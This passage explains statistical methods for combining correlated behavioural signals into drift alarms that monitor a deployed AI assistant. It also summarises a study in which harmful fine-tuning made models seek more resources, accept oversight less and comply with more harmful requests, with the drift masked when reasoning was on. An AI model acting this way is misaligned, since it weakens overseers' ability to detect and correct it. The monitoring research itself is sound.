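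*Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) gives the general argument for splitting the allowed false-alarm rate equally between the sum and maximum tests. The combined test is at least as powerful as either test run at half the allowed rate, and when that rate is small, halving it reduces each test's power only slightly. With only five signals, the loss is noticeable, as the table shows. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) finds that when few signals shift, the sum test's power can fall to its false-alarm rate, while a combined test still detects the change.

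The Cauchy combination averages transformed versions of the two p-values instead of doubling the smaller one. According to *Inverse Norm Weighted Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2025), it has more power. The gain is largest when both rules give moderate evidence. If each has a p-value of 0.02, the Cauchy combination gives 0.02 and doubling gives 0.04. For the refusal rate at 3, where only one rule gives strong evidence, the results are almost the same, at 0.0126 for the Cauchy combination and 0.0135 for doubling.

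Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, extend the idea to three statistics for data that arrive continuously: one for changes concentrated in a single stream, one for changes in a few streams, and one for changes in many. They scale each statistic to have an alarm threshold of 1 so that all three can be displayed together. This display would suit a monitoring team because the statistic that crosses its threshold gives a first indication of how widespread the drift is.

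### An overall score that did not move

Kaplan offers some evidence on whether drift in language models is concentrated in a few signals. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from none to all, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so that differences would reflect the harmful content rather than fine-tuning itself. A separate language model classified each reply to a set of test questions as aligned or not.

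To measure noise, every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is due to chance. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval for this difference wrongly excluded zero twice on questions about self-interest, once on questions about accepting oversight, and never on harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such errors for each type of question.

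A preliminary run on Qwen provides the most direct evidence about composites. It tested seven dimensions of alignment with 47 questions in six wordings each. After fully harmful training, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. But the share fell by about 18 points on self-interest, which tests whether the model declines to expand its own resources or access. It also fell by about 16 points on acceptance of oversight, though that result was borderline.

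These figures resemble the refusal-rate example. The interval for self-interest ran from about 7 to 30 points, which implies a z-score of roughly 3 and a p-value of about 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for seven dimensions. The z-score for the overall score is about 1. There may also have been some cancellation. If the seven dimensions counted equally, falls of 18 and 16 points would have lowered the average by nearly 5 points, so the other five must have risen slightly, perhaps by chance.

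The estimate for the dimension that moved most in a small trial will usually be too high, because chance helps determine which dimension that is. Kaplan therefore wrote 30 new questions on self-interest and tested the models again. The fall was smaller this time, at 12 points, but the interval of 8 to 17 was well above zero. The same training also raised compliance with harmful requests to 38%, compared with 13% for the unmodified model.

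This is limited evidence that drift is usually concentrated. The paper is a first version by a single author, dated 18 October 2026, and the drift came from deliberately fine-tuning two small models, not from a provider's updates. Most doses had only one training run. The comparison between the overall score and its parts uses only the preliminary run, which was too small to rule out modest shifts in the other dimensions. The overall score was also simply the share of aligned answers, not a sum of z-scores.

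### Drift that the answers did not show

Kaplan's other main finding is that measured drift can depend on whether Qwen reasons step by step before it answers, a problem that neither a sum nor a maximum can solve. Operators can shorten this reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. With reasoning on, self-interest hardly moved until the harmful share reached 90%, but with it off, the same fine-tuned models became steadily less aligned as that share increased.

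| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Measurements of the model's internal activations changed steadily with the dose, as the answers did with reasoning off. But training on correct advice also changed some of these measurements considerably, so on their own they are evidence that a model has changed, but not that the change is harmful.

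No weighting could have recovered this drift from the answers given with reasoning on. At the 75% dose, acceptance of oversight rose by 0.3 points and self-interest fell by 1.2, both within the noise. Scores from a second scorer, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also showed almost no change on either dimension or on harmful requests. Larger weights would have magnified the noise as much as any trace of drift. Kaplan recommends testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off. In a composite alarm, each setting would need its own descriptors and baseline.

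## Correlated signals and double-counting

The calculations so far have treated the assistant's five signals as independent, but reply length, list items and reading difficulty correlate at 0.8 with one another in stable weeks. Adding them as if each were separate evidence is double-counting, and it causes two problems. First, the operator underestimates how much the sum varies, so the alarm goes off too often. Second, the three signals rise and fall together, so they are in effect overweighted, and the composite mostly measures how long and elaborate the replies are. Correcting the threshold fixes the first problem but not the second.

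### The variance of a correlated sum

The square-root rule relied on the cross products of the errors averaging 0. If two standardised signals have a correlation of r, the product of their errors averages r instead, and the variance of their sum is 2 + 2r rather than 2. For n signals with nominal weights w, the general formula is

Var(C) = (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) + 2 × (the sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all pairs)

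The assistant's five signals form ten pairs. Seven have a correlation of 0 and three have a correlation of 0.8. With every weight set to 1, the variance is

5 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 9.8

The standard deviation is therefore 3.13, not √5 = 2.24. Dividing the week's composite of 6.0 by 3.13 gives 1.92 instead of 2.68, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.03. A stable assistant would produce such a week about once every eight months, rather than once every five years.

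An operator who assumed independence and wanted false alarms in 1% of stable weeks would set the threshold at 2.33 × 2.24 = 5.2. But the composite passes 5.2 in about 4.8% of stable weeks, or five false alarms in two years instead of one. Raising the threshold to 2.33 × 3.13 = 7.3 restores the 1% rate, but the power to detect a shift of 1.2 in every descriptor is then 34%, compared with the 64% calculated for independent signals.

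Correlation can also reduce the variance of the sum. Suppose the operator had treated a fall in list items as worrying, while still watching for rises in the other four descriptors. Reversing the sign of that signal makes two of the three correlations negative, and the variance drops from 9.8 to 3.4. Assuming independence would then make the threshold too high, and the alarm would miss drift it could have detected.

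### How many signals the five are worth

When all pairs have the same correlation r, the variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)r. A common shift of d raises the sum by nd, so the standardised composite has a mean of

nd / √(n + n(n − 1)r) = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

For independent signals the mean was d√n. The quantity under the root therefore takes the place of n, and is the effective number of signals:

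effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three length signals together give about as much precision as 3 / 2.6 = 1.15 independent signals. The average correlation over all ten pairs is 0.24, so the full set of five gives about as much precision as 5 / 1.96 = 2.55 independent signals.

The effective number has a ceiling of 1/r, which it approaches as n grows:

| Correlation between every pair | 5 signals | 20 signals | 100 signals | Ceiling |
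|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Detecting a shift of 0.6 with 80% power took 28 independent signals. If every pair of signals has a correlation of only 0.1, which would be easy to overlook, an equally weighted sum can't reach that power, no matter how many signals it includes.

The ceiling exists because the signals share part of their error. When every pair correlates at r, the average of n signals has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The second term comes from each signal's own error and shrinks as the operator adds signals. The first term comes from the shared error and stays the same no matter how many signals are averaged.

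### Where shared error comes from

The simplest source of correlation is a common cause in the world, such as an exam season, when users ask longer questions and get longer, harder replies with more lists. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, mentions the equivalent problem in genetics, where an unmeasured confounder can make the results of many tests depend on one another. Reusing the same data for several tests also makes their results dependent.

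A monitoring team reuses data when it calculates several descriptors from the same prompts and replies. Suppose all five of the assistant's descriptors come from the same 200 conversations each week. If that sample happens to include a dozen requests for detailed travel plans, length and list items will both be high. Drawing a separate sample for each descriptor would remove this part of the correlation, but not the part caused by events such as an exam season, which affect every sample.

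An automated judge could also make signals correlated. The assistant's refusal and hedging rates are independent, but they might become correlated if one language model graded both and was sometimes too quick to label a reply as cautious. A correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the variance of the composite from 9.8 to 10.8 and lower the week's score from 1.92 to 1.83.

A change in the judge is harder to deal with. If the provider updates the judge, all its grades may shift at once. Correlations from the reference window would not predict this, because the judge stayed the same throughout that period. The operator can check by having the new judge regrade some old transcripts. If the new grades differ from the original ones, at least part of the apparent drift comes from the judge.

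### Nominal weight and real influence

In the assistant's composite, the length family has three of the five equal weights, or 60% of the nominal weight. The sum of its three signals has a variance of 3 + 4.8 = 7.8. Since the family is independent of the other two signals, its effective weight, meaning its share of the composite's variance, is 7.8 / 9.8, or about 80%. Refusals and hedging each have an effective weight of about 10%, half of their nominal 20%.

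This matters when only one behaviour changes. The three length signals reach the corrected threshold of 7.3 if each rises by only 2.4 standard deviations while the other signals stay at 0. The refusal rate would have to rise by 7.3 standard deviations to reach it alone, from 4.0% to about 7.6%. An operator who chose equal weights to treat all five behaviours alike therefore has an alarm that responds mainly to wordiness.

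The same problem occurs in rankings of countries and universities, which also add up weighted indicators. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who evaluates staff by giving equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administrative work. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are independent of both. The squared correlation with the total score is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a member of staff could reasonably complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

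Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. When the relationships are linear, this equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the total. For the assistant, it is 2.6² / 9.8 = 0.69 for each length signal and 1 / 9.8 = 0.10 for refusals. These figures add to more than 1 across the five signals because holding reply length fixed also removes much of the variation in list items. Effective weights always add to 1, which makes them convenient for comparing families. But Paruolo and colleagues point out that an effective weight can be negative when a signal moves against the rest of the composite, so it isn't always a share of the variance.

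The paper applies its measure to six published indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, the nominal weights of four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%. The indicators correlated with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, and their measured influence was almost equal. Holding any one fixed would have reduced the variance of the index by roughly 77% to 84%. In such a case the weights are "little more than cosmetic". In a 2008 university ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but accounted for only about 9% of the total influence.

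Negative correlations caused the largest discrepancy. Two parts of the Sustainable Society Index had equal nominal weights, but holding one fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the variance, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth.

Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each indicator its stated importance in five of the indices. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing well on that indicator. A monitoring team with several overlapping descriptors may face the same problem, and would then have to change which descriptors it uses or how it combines them.

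### When correlation is not a fault

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes double-counting as follows. If two indicators measure the same thing and have weights w₁ and w₂, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂. But the handbook warns against reducing weights just because two indicators are correlated, since different measures of the same broad subject almost always are. In its example, from an index of how ready businesses are to use the internet, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003. The correlation cannot show whether these are two measures of one thing or two different steps in adopting technology that both deserve full weight.

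Psychometricians distinguish between reflective and formative indicators. Reflective indicators are effects of one underlying trait, like the readings of three thermometers in the same room. Dropping one makes the average a little noisier but does not change what it measures. Formative indicators are parts of what is being measured, like rent, food and transport in the cost of living. These costs may rise together, but leaving out rent would still make the total wrong.

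For the assistant, reply length, list items and reading difficulty are probably reflective, since all three rise when the model gives more elaborate answers. A composite that measured harm to users might add up invented citations, lost files and wrongly refused requests. A bad update could cause all three and make them strongly correlated, but a user who lost a file and also received an invented citation has been harmed twice. Reducing the weights because of the correlation would understate the total harm.

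Whether it is a mistake to weight a family of signals heavily therefore depends on the composite's purpose. Whatever the purpose, the threshold has to allow for harms that occur together, because they make the total vary more from week to week, whether or not each deserves full weight. Ignoring that extra variation leads to overconfidence.

A common statistic for judging whether indicators share a trait is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of indicators n and their average correlation r:

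alpha = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The *State-of-the-art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (2002), from the European Commission's Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen, says that most applications treat a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 or higher as evidence of one underlying construct. The length family has an alpha of 0.92, and all five signals together have an alpha of 0.61, which fits the operator's grouping. However, alpha also rises with the number of indicators. Twenty signals with pairwise correlations of only 0.2 have an alpha of 0.83, although any two of them have little in common. The operator should also look at the individual correlations and consider what could cause them.

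Drift that affects many descriptors makes them move together, which is what the composite is meant to detect. If the data used to estimate the correlations include weeks with real drift, the estimates will be too high and the alarm will be less sensitive to the next drift of the same kind.

### Using the measured covariance

A direct way to correct overconfidence is to measure the correlations in the reference window and put them into the variance formula. For standardised signals, correlation equals covariance, the more general measure of how two quantities vary together. This correction to Stouffer's method is known as Strube's method, and it gives the assistant's 1.92. The resulting p-value is exact if the signals are jointly normal and the correlations are accurate.

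The accuracy of the measured correlations depends on the number of stable weeks. With 52 weeks, the 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.67 to 0.88. The composite would be 2.00 if all three correlations were at the low end of that interval and 1.87 if they were all at the high end, so the uncertainty hardly matters. With 12 weeks, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94, and the composite could be anywhere from 2.19 to 1.84.

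Fisher's method has a similar correction, called Brown's method. When nothing has changed, Fisher's statistic X for five tests averages 10, whether or not the tests are correlated. Its variance is 20 if they are independent. A correlation of 0.8 between two signals gives their terms in X a covariance of about 3.08. The three correlated pairs add 2 × 3 × 3.08 = 18.5, which raises the variance to 38.5.

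Brown's method then finds a stretched chi-squared distribution with the same mean and variance. The stretching factor is 38.5 / (2 × 10) = 1.92, and the degrees of freedom are 2 × 10² / 38.5 = 5.2 instead of 10. Dividing the assistant's X of 21.6 by 1.92 gives 11.2, which has a p-value of about 0.05, compared with 0.017 from Fisher's method without the correction.

Genetics offers a large test of these corrections because neighbouring variants in a gene are often inherited together. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, used real genetic data from 102 people, covering 30,910 genes. For each gene, they randomly labelled people as "cases" or "controls" 1,000 times and tested for an association at the 5% level each time. Since the labels were random, every positive result was a false alarm.

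Without a correction, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods raised too many false alarms, sometimes far too many, and the excess grew with the correlation between variants. The Bonferroni correction raised too few. Brown's method averaged the intended 5% false-alarm rate and varied least from gene to gene. Strube's method was slightly above 5%, probably because the tests were two-sided and the converted p-values were not jointly normal. The assistant's one-sided signals don't have this problem. Brown's method has separate versions for one-sided and two-sided tests, and the one-sided version gave worse results on these two-sided tests.

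Cinar and Viechtbauer also tested a shortcut that replaces the number of tests with an "effective number of tests". This number estimates how many separate chances there are for a low p-value, and differs from the effective number of signals. Four published formulas for it gave 13, 15, 18 and 20 for a gene with 23 variants. None of the formulas brought Fisher's or Stouffer's method close enough to the intended false-alarm rate.

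The four formulas give between 4 and 5 effective tests for the assistant's five signals, because three overlapping descriptors still offer several chances for one unusual reading. Using 4 in Stouffer's method would reduce the composite only from 2.68 to 2.40, with a p-value of 0.008. The correct figure for a sum is 2.55 effective signals, which reduces the composite to 1.92, with a p-value of 0.03. An effective number of tests is more suitable for a largest-signal rule, where it can make the Bonferroni correction less strict.

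### Harmonic mean and Cauchy combinations

The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination need no estimate of the correlations. If nothing has changed, the reciprocal of a p-value, 1/p, exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t. If two tests are identical, the average of their reciprocals equals either one, so it also exceeds t with probability 1/t. If they are independent, the average exceeds t mostly when one reciprocal exceeds 2t. Each reciprocal has probability 1/(2t) of doing so, which again gives a total of about 1/t. The probability is therefore nearly the same in both cases, whereas the standard deviation of a sum of two z-scores is 1.41 for independent tests and 2 for identical ones.

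The harmonic mean p-value is the reciprocal of this average. According to Wilson, it can be read as an ordinary p-value when it is small, but at higher values it slightly understates the false-alarm rate. With ten tests, an actual false-alarm rate of 5% requires a harmonic mean below 0.040, and a rate of 1% requires one below 0.0094.

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, use a different transformation with the same kind of extreme values:

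T = the average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π)

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If every pair of z-scores follows a two-dimensional normal distribution, the false-alarm rate of the Cauchy combination test approaches the intended rate as the threshold gets stricter, whatever the correlations. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relax this assumption in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* and show that six common models of dependence satisfy the weaker version.

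The guarantee applies strictly only to very small p-values. *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests* (Chakraborty, 2025) shows that in this limit the harmonic mean has the intended false-alarm rate regardless of how the smallest p-values depend on one another, while the Cauchy combination's rate is never higher than intended but is often lower. This gives less assurance to an operator who accepts false alarms in 5% of weeks. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020) mentions thresholds by Vovk and Wang that are safe at any level, even under the worst possible dependence, but they must be stricter.

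Like the harmonic mean, the Cauchy combination does not pool weak evidence, so the assistant's five p-values of 0.115 still combine to 0.115. Both methods improve on the Bonferroni correction, which gave 0.58. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) makes this comparison for identical p-values, but also explains that the advantage vanishes in the limit if p-values become nearly independent as they approach zero. This happens with normally distributed signals at any correlation below 1. At practical thresholds there can still be a gain when the signals overlap strongly, and *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) finds one in settings such as applying several methods to the same dataset.

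In Wilson's own example, a study of neuroticism in about 171,000 people, no single variant on chromosome 12 was significant after correction for 6.5 million tests. With the harmonic mean, stretches of the chromosome that contained several near misses were significant. These near misses were strong results that had failed a very strict correction (one had a p-value of 0.00000024), whereas a week in which every descriptor drifts by 1.2 standard deviations has only weak results.

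Another drawback of the Cauchy combination for one-sided monitoring is that a p-value close to 1 gives a large negative term. If refusals rise by three standard deviations and hedging falls by three, the two terms are about +236 and −236 and cancel, as they would in a plain sum. The harmonic mean does not have this problem, because the reciprocal of a p-value is never below 1.

### Pruning and one vote per family

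Correcting the false-alarm rate leaves the length family with 80% of the composite's variance. To reduce this share, the operator has to change the weights or the signals. The simplest way is to prune the signals, keeping one from each group of near-duplicates. The OECD handbook describes this as a common response to double-counting and adds that a shorter list is easier to understand.

If the operator keeps reply length and drops list items and reading difficulty, the composite for the week is 3.6 / √3 = 2.08, higher than the 1.92 from all five signals. The two dropped signals added little new information but made the length family dominate the sum. But pruning can also hide drift. If an update made the assistant turn ordinary paragraphs into bullet points without making its replies longer, the pruned composite would not change.

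The alternative is to keep all the signals but give each family one vote. For the assistant, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the three length signals, which gives 1.2.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of that average in stable weeks, which is √7.8 / 3 = 0.93. The family's signal is then 1.2 / 0.93 = 1.29.
3. Add the refusal and hedging signals and standardise the sum: (1.29 + 1.2 + 1.2) / √3 = 2.13.

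The p-value is about 0.017. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the power to detect a shift of 1.2 in every descriptor is 42%, compared with 34% for the plain sum. Each family now accounts for a third of the variance. The next section covers weights that use the full covariance, which would do only slightly better here.

Step 2 is easy to forget. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the average varies less than a single signal and would count for less if the operator skipped this step. With correlations of 0.8, the family would have 30% of the variance instead of 33%, but with correlations of 0.2 it would have only 19%.

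Averaging overlapping signals before combining them with others has a precedent in economic policy. The Institute for the Protection and Security of the Citizen describes an index of regional problems that the European Communities published in 1984, based on output per worker, output per head and unemployment. The first two overlapped strongly, so the designers averaged them and restandardised the result before combining it with unemployment.

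Giving each family equal weight works only if the signals are grouped correctly. If the operator put reading difficulty in its own family, reasoning that it measures vocabulary and not length, two of the four families would largely measure the same thing and together account for 65% of the variance. Families may also correlate with one another, so the operator still needs to measure the variance of the final composite.

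The table compares the remedies on three patterns of readings.

| p-value from each method | All five signals at 1.2 | Length family at 2, others at 0 | Refusal rate at 3, others at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, assuming independence | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Sum, with measured covariance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Brown's method | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.115 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Cauchy combination | 0.115 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
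| Reply length only, plus refusals and hedging | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| One vote per family | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The first two columns show the advantage and the drawback of giving each family one vote. With the measured covariance alone, the sum gives the same p-value whether all five behaviours have shifted slightly or the replies have merely become more elaborate. With one vote per family, the broad shift counts as stronger evidence and the shift in length as weaker evidence. An operator who considers longer replies a serious problem in themselves may not want this, and could give that family a larger weight.

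Grouping also dilutes drift that affects only one signal in a family. If list items rise by 3 and nothing else moves, the composite with one vote per family reaches only 0.62, compared with 0.96 for the plain sum with measured covariance. A largest-signal rule run alongside the composite would still detect the change if it checks the five original signals rather than the three family averages.

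## Choosing the weights

Giving each family one vote raised the assistant's composite from 1.92 to 2.13 because it reduced the weight of the three length signals. If the operator knew how the next drift would move each signal, a formula would give the best weights. The operator rarely knows this, and otherwise has to use equal weights, expert judgement, or some property of the data.

### The best weights for a known drift

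Suppose the operator knows the expected shift dᵢ in each signal. The covariance matrix, written Σ, lists the variance of every signal and the covariance of every pair. Increasing one signal's weight slightly adds to the composite's expected shift in proportion to dᵢ. It also adds noise, in proportion to that signal's covariance with the composite. If one signal offered more shift for the same noise than another, moving weight to it would improve the composite. At the best weights no such improvement is possible, so each signal's covariance with the composite must be proportional to its expected shift. The weights that satisfy this condition are

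w = Σ⁻¹d

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles both the composite and its standard deviation.

If the assistant's five signals all shift equally, we can set every dᵢ to 1. Refusals and hedging are independent of everything else, so each gets a weight of 1. If each of the three length signals has weight w, its covariance with the composite is w + 0.8w + 0.8w = 2.6w. Setting this equal to 1 gives w = 0.38. The weighted sum of the week's readings is then 3.78, its standard deviation is 1.78, and the standardised composite is 2.13.

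One vote per family, which in effect gives each length signal a weight of 0.36, produces a composite of 2.130, compared with 2.131 from the full formula. In this example, the full formula gains almost nothing over sensible grouping.

### Why the formula is hard to use

The best weights for one drift can detect another poorly. If the operator expected only list items to rise, the formula would give list items a weight of 1, reply length and reading difficulty −0.44 each, and the other two signals 0. Subtracting the overlapping signals removes much of the noise they share with list items. A rise of 1.2 in list items alone would produce a composite of 2.23. But in the week when all five signals stood at 1.2, the same weights would produce only 0.25.

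The operator also has to estimate the covariance matrix from a limited number of stable weeks. Suppose the three length signals have pairwise correlations of 0.8, but by chance the estimates are 0.85 for the two pairs that include reply length and 0.75 for the other pair. The weight of reply length would fall from 0.38 to 0.16, and the weights of the other two length signals would each rise to 0.49. These changes would come from sampling error, so the operator shouldn't read them as differences in the importance of the descriptors.

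In this case the composite would be almost as good, but larger errors do significant harm, which the effective number of signals can measure. With perfectly known best weights, the five signals are equivalent to 3.15 independent ones, compared with 2.55 for the plain sum. If the weekly values are jointly normal and independent from week to week, weights estimated from 52 stable weeks give an effective number of about 2.9 on average. Weights estimated from 12 weeks give only 2.1, so the operator would do better to leave all the weights equal. Estimated weights match the plain sum at about 21 stable weeks.

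More descriptors make this worse. With 52 weeks of data, estimated weights keep an average of 92% of the achievable effective number for five descriptors, 54% for 25 descriptors, and 25% for 40 descriptors. With 52 or more descriptors, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used.

### The forecast-combination puzzle

Economists have the same problem when they average several forecasts of a quantity such as inflation. The forecasts' errors are correlated, and if the forecasts are unbiased, the best weights come from the same formula with every dᵢ set to 1. In practice, though, a simple average often does better than estimated weights. This finding is called the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name to Stock and Watson, who compared many weighting schemes in 2004.

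Estimation error is the leading explanation. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) explains that Smith and Wallis showed that when the best weights are nearly equal, the error from estimating them can outweigh the benefit. Estimated weights can lie further from the true best weights than equal weights do. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the best weights often improve too little on equal weights to make up for the estimation error. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), Elliott and Liao later found that under realistic restrictions on the covariance matrix, this improvement can be small even before accounting for estimation error.

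*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because variation in the underlying forecasting models obscures the effect of the weights. When estimated weights fail to beat the simple average in these tests, the result is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of weights perform equally well.

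Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights are best exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. The assistant's signals don't meet this condition, because the row for each length signal adds up to 2.6 and the other two rows each add up to 1. If the operator replaced the three length signals with one standardised family signal, every row would add up to 1, and equal weights would be best for an equal shift in all three resulting signals.

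Feng and colleagues also tested a blend of estimated and equal weights, choosing the proportions from the data. They used 13 economic and financial predictors to forecast US stock returns from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, the blend reduced squared error by up to 5.4% compared with forecasting the historical average, and it gave some improvement even where estimated weights and equal weights each did worse than that average. At horizons of 12 and 24 months, versions of the estimated weights did better than the blend. The gains shrank when the researchers extended the data to 2024.

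For the assistant, averaging the equal and best weights (after scaling each set to add up to 1) would give a composite of 2.07. That is most of the way from 1.92 with equal weights to 2.13 with the best weights, and it limits the damage if the estimated covariance is wrong.

### Equal weights in psychology

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few standardised variables: human judges' predictions, a "model of the judges" with weights inferred from those predictions, and a regression with weights fitted to the actual outcomes. Dawes and Corrigan had also tried random weights with the correct signs. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcome in three of the datasets.

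| Outcome | Cases | Variables | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades in Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings in Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges and the models of the judges every time. They also beat regression in the two smaller datasets, but regression was clearly better in the largest, which had 78 patients per variable. Dawes suggests that regression needs as many as 15 to 20 observations per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

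Equal weights do well because moderate changes near the best weights make little difference to the result, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". For example, if X and Y are independent and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Positive correlations between variables make different weighted sums even more alike.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to bound the loss from using equal weights. His theorem is that, for k uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, using 0.5 for all of them reduces the explained variance by less than k/96 on average. The correct figure is k/48, because a quantity spread evenly over a range of 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12 = 1/48. With three predictors, the average loss is about 6% of the outcome's variance.

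Wainer advises discarding any variable whose direction is doubtful, giving the rest the correct sign, standardising them and adding them up. A monitoring team can follow these steps even if it has no past incidents to learn from.

### Where equal weights fall short

In *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, Rozeboom (1979) objected that the assumptions of Wainer's theorem can hold for at most three predictors. When predictors are uncorrelated, the share of the variance they explain is the sum of their squared coefficients, which cannot exceed 1. Under Wainer's assumptions the squared coefficients average more than 0.25, so four of them would add up to more than 1.

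Rozeboom derived a more general approximation. If v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, the squared correlation between the weighted and equally weighted sums is typically about

1 / (1 + v²(1 − alpha))

where alpha is Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency from the previous section. For weights spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, v² is 1/3. With uncorrelated signals the squared correlation is then 0.75. With twenty signals that correlate at 0.2 with one another, alpha is 0.83 and the squared correlation rises to 0.95. Equal weights are therefore safest when a composite contains many related signals.

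The formula assumes that the weights differ in no particular pattern, and Rozeboom warns that an unfavourable pattern can reduce the similarity a lot. For the assistant, the best weights for an equal shift have a v² of 0.23 and alpha is 0.61, so the formula predicts a squared correlation of 0.92 with the equally weighted sum. The true value is 0.81, because the weights differ according to whether a signal belongs to the length family.

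Two weighted sums can be highly correlated and still differ enough in power to matter for an alarm. The equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.90 with the best weighted sum, but its power to detect a shift in every descriptor is 34%, compared with 42% for the best. With a correlation that high, a ranking of job applicants would hardly change, but the alarm would miss about one more of every twelve weeks in which every descriptor shifts.

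The evidence from psychology also concerns cases where the direction of the relationship is known. Higher grades and test scores usually predict success at university, but a longer reply may be better or worse for the user. If the operator follows Wainer's rule and drops reply length for this reason, the composite will miss any drift in it.

### Expert judgement and the Agent Stability Index

Experts who know the system can choose the weights directly. This lets them include knowledge that is not in the data, such as which behaviours a recent update was meant to change.

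Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing and coding variables than at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. A monitoring team could therefore ask experts to choose the descriptors, say which direction of change in each is worrying, and group overlapping measures into families, but not to decide whether a weight should be 0.25 or 0.30.

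The Agent Stability Index uses weights as precise as these. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the index for systems in which several language-model agents work together and pass tasks to one another. It combines twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | Group weight | Weight of each metric | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | 0.100 | Similarity of answers, stability of reasoning |
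| Tool usage | 0.25 | 0.083 | Choice and order of tools |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | 0.083 | Agreement, efficiency of handoffs |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | 0.067 | Output length, new types of error, human intervention |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when it falls below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

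Rath neither derives the weights nor tests other values. The low weight on the rate of human intervention is hard to justify, because Rath calls that rate "the ultimate drift indicator". It is in the group with the lowest weight and counts for only 0.067, the same as output length. In Rath's simulations, the index starts at about 0.94. If the human-intervention metric fell to zero and everything else stayed the same, the index would still be about 0.88, well above the alarm threshold.

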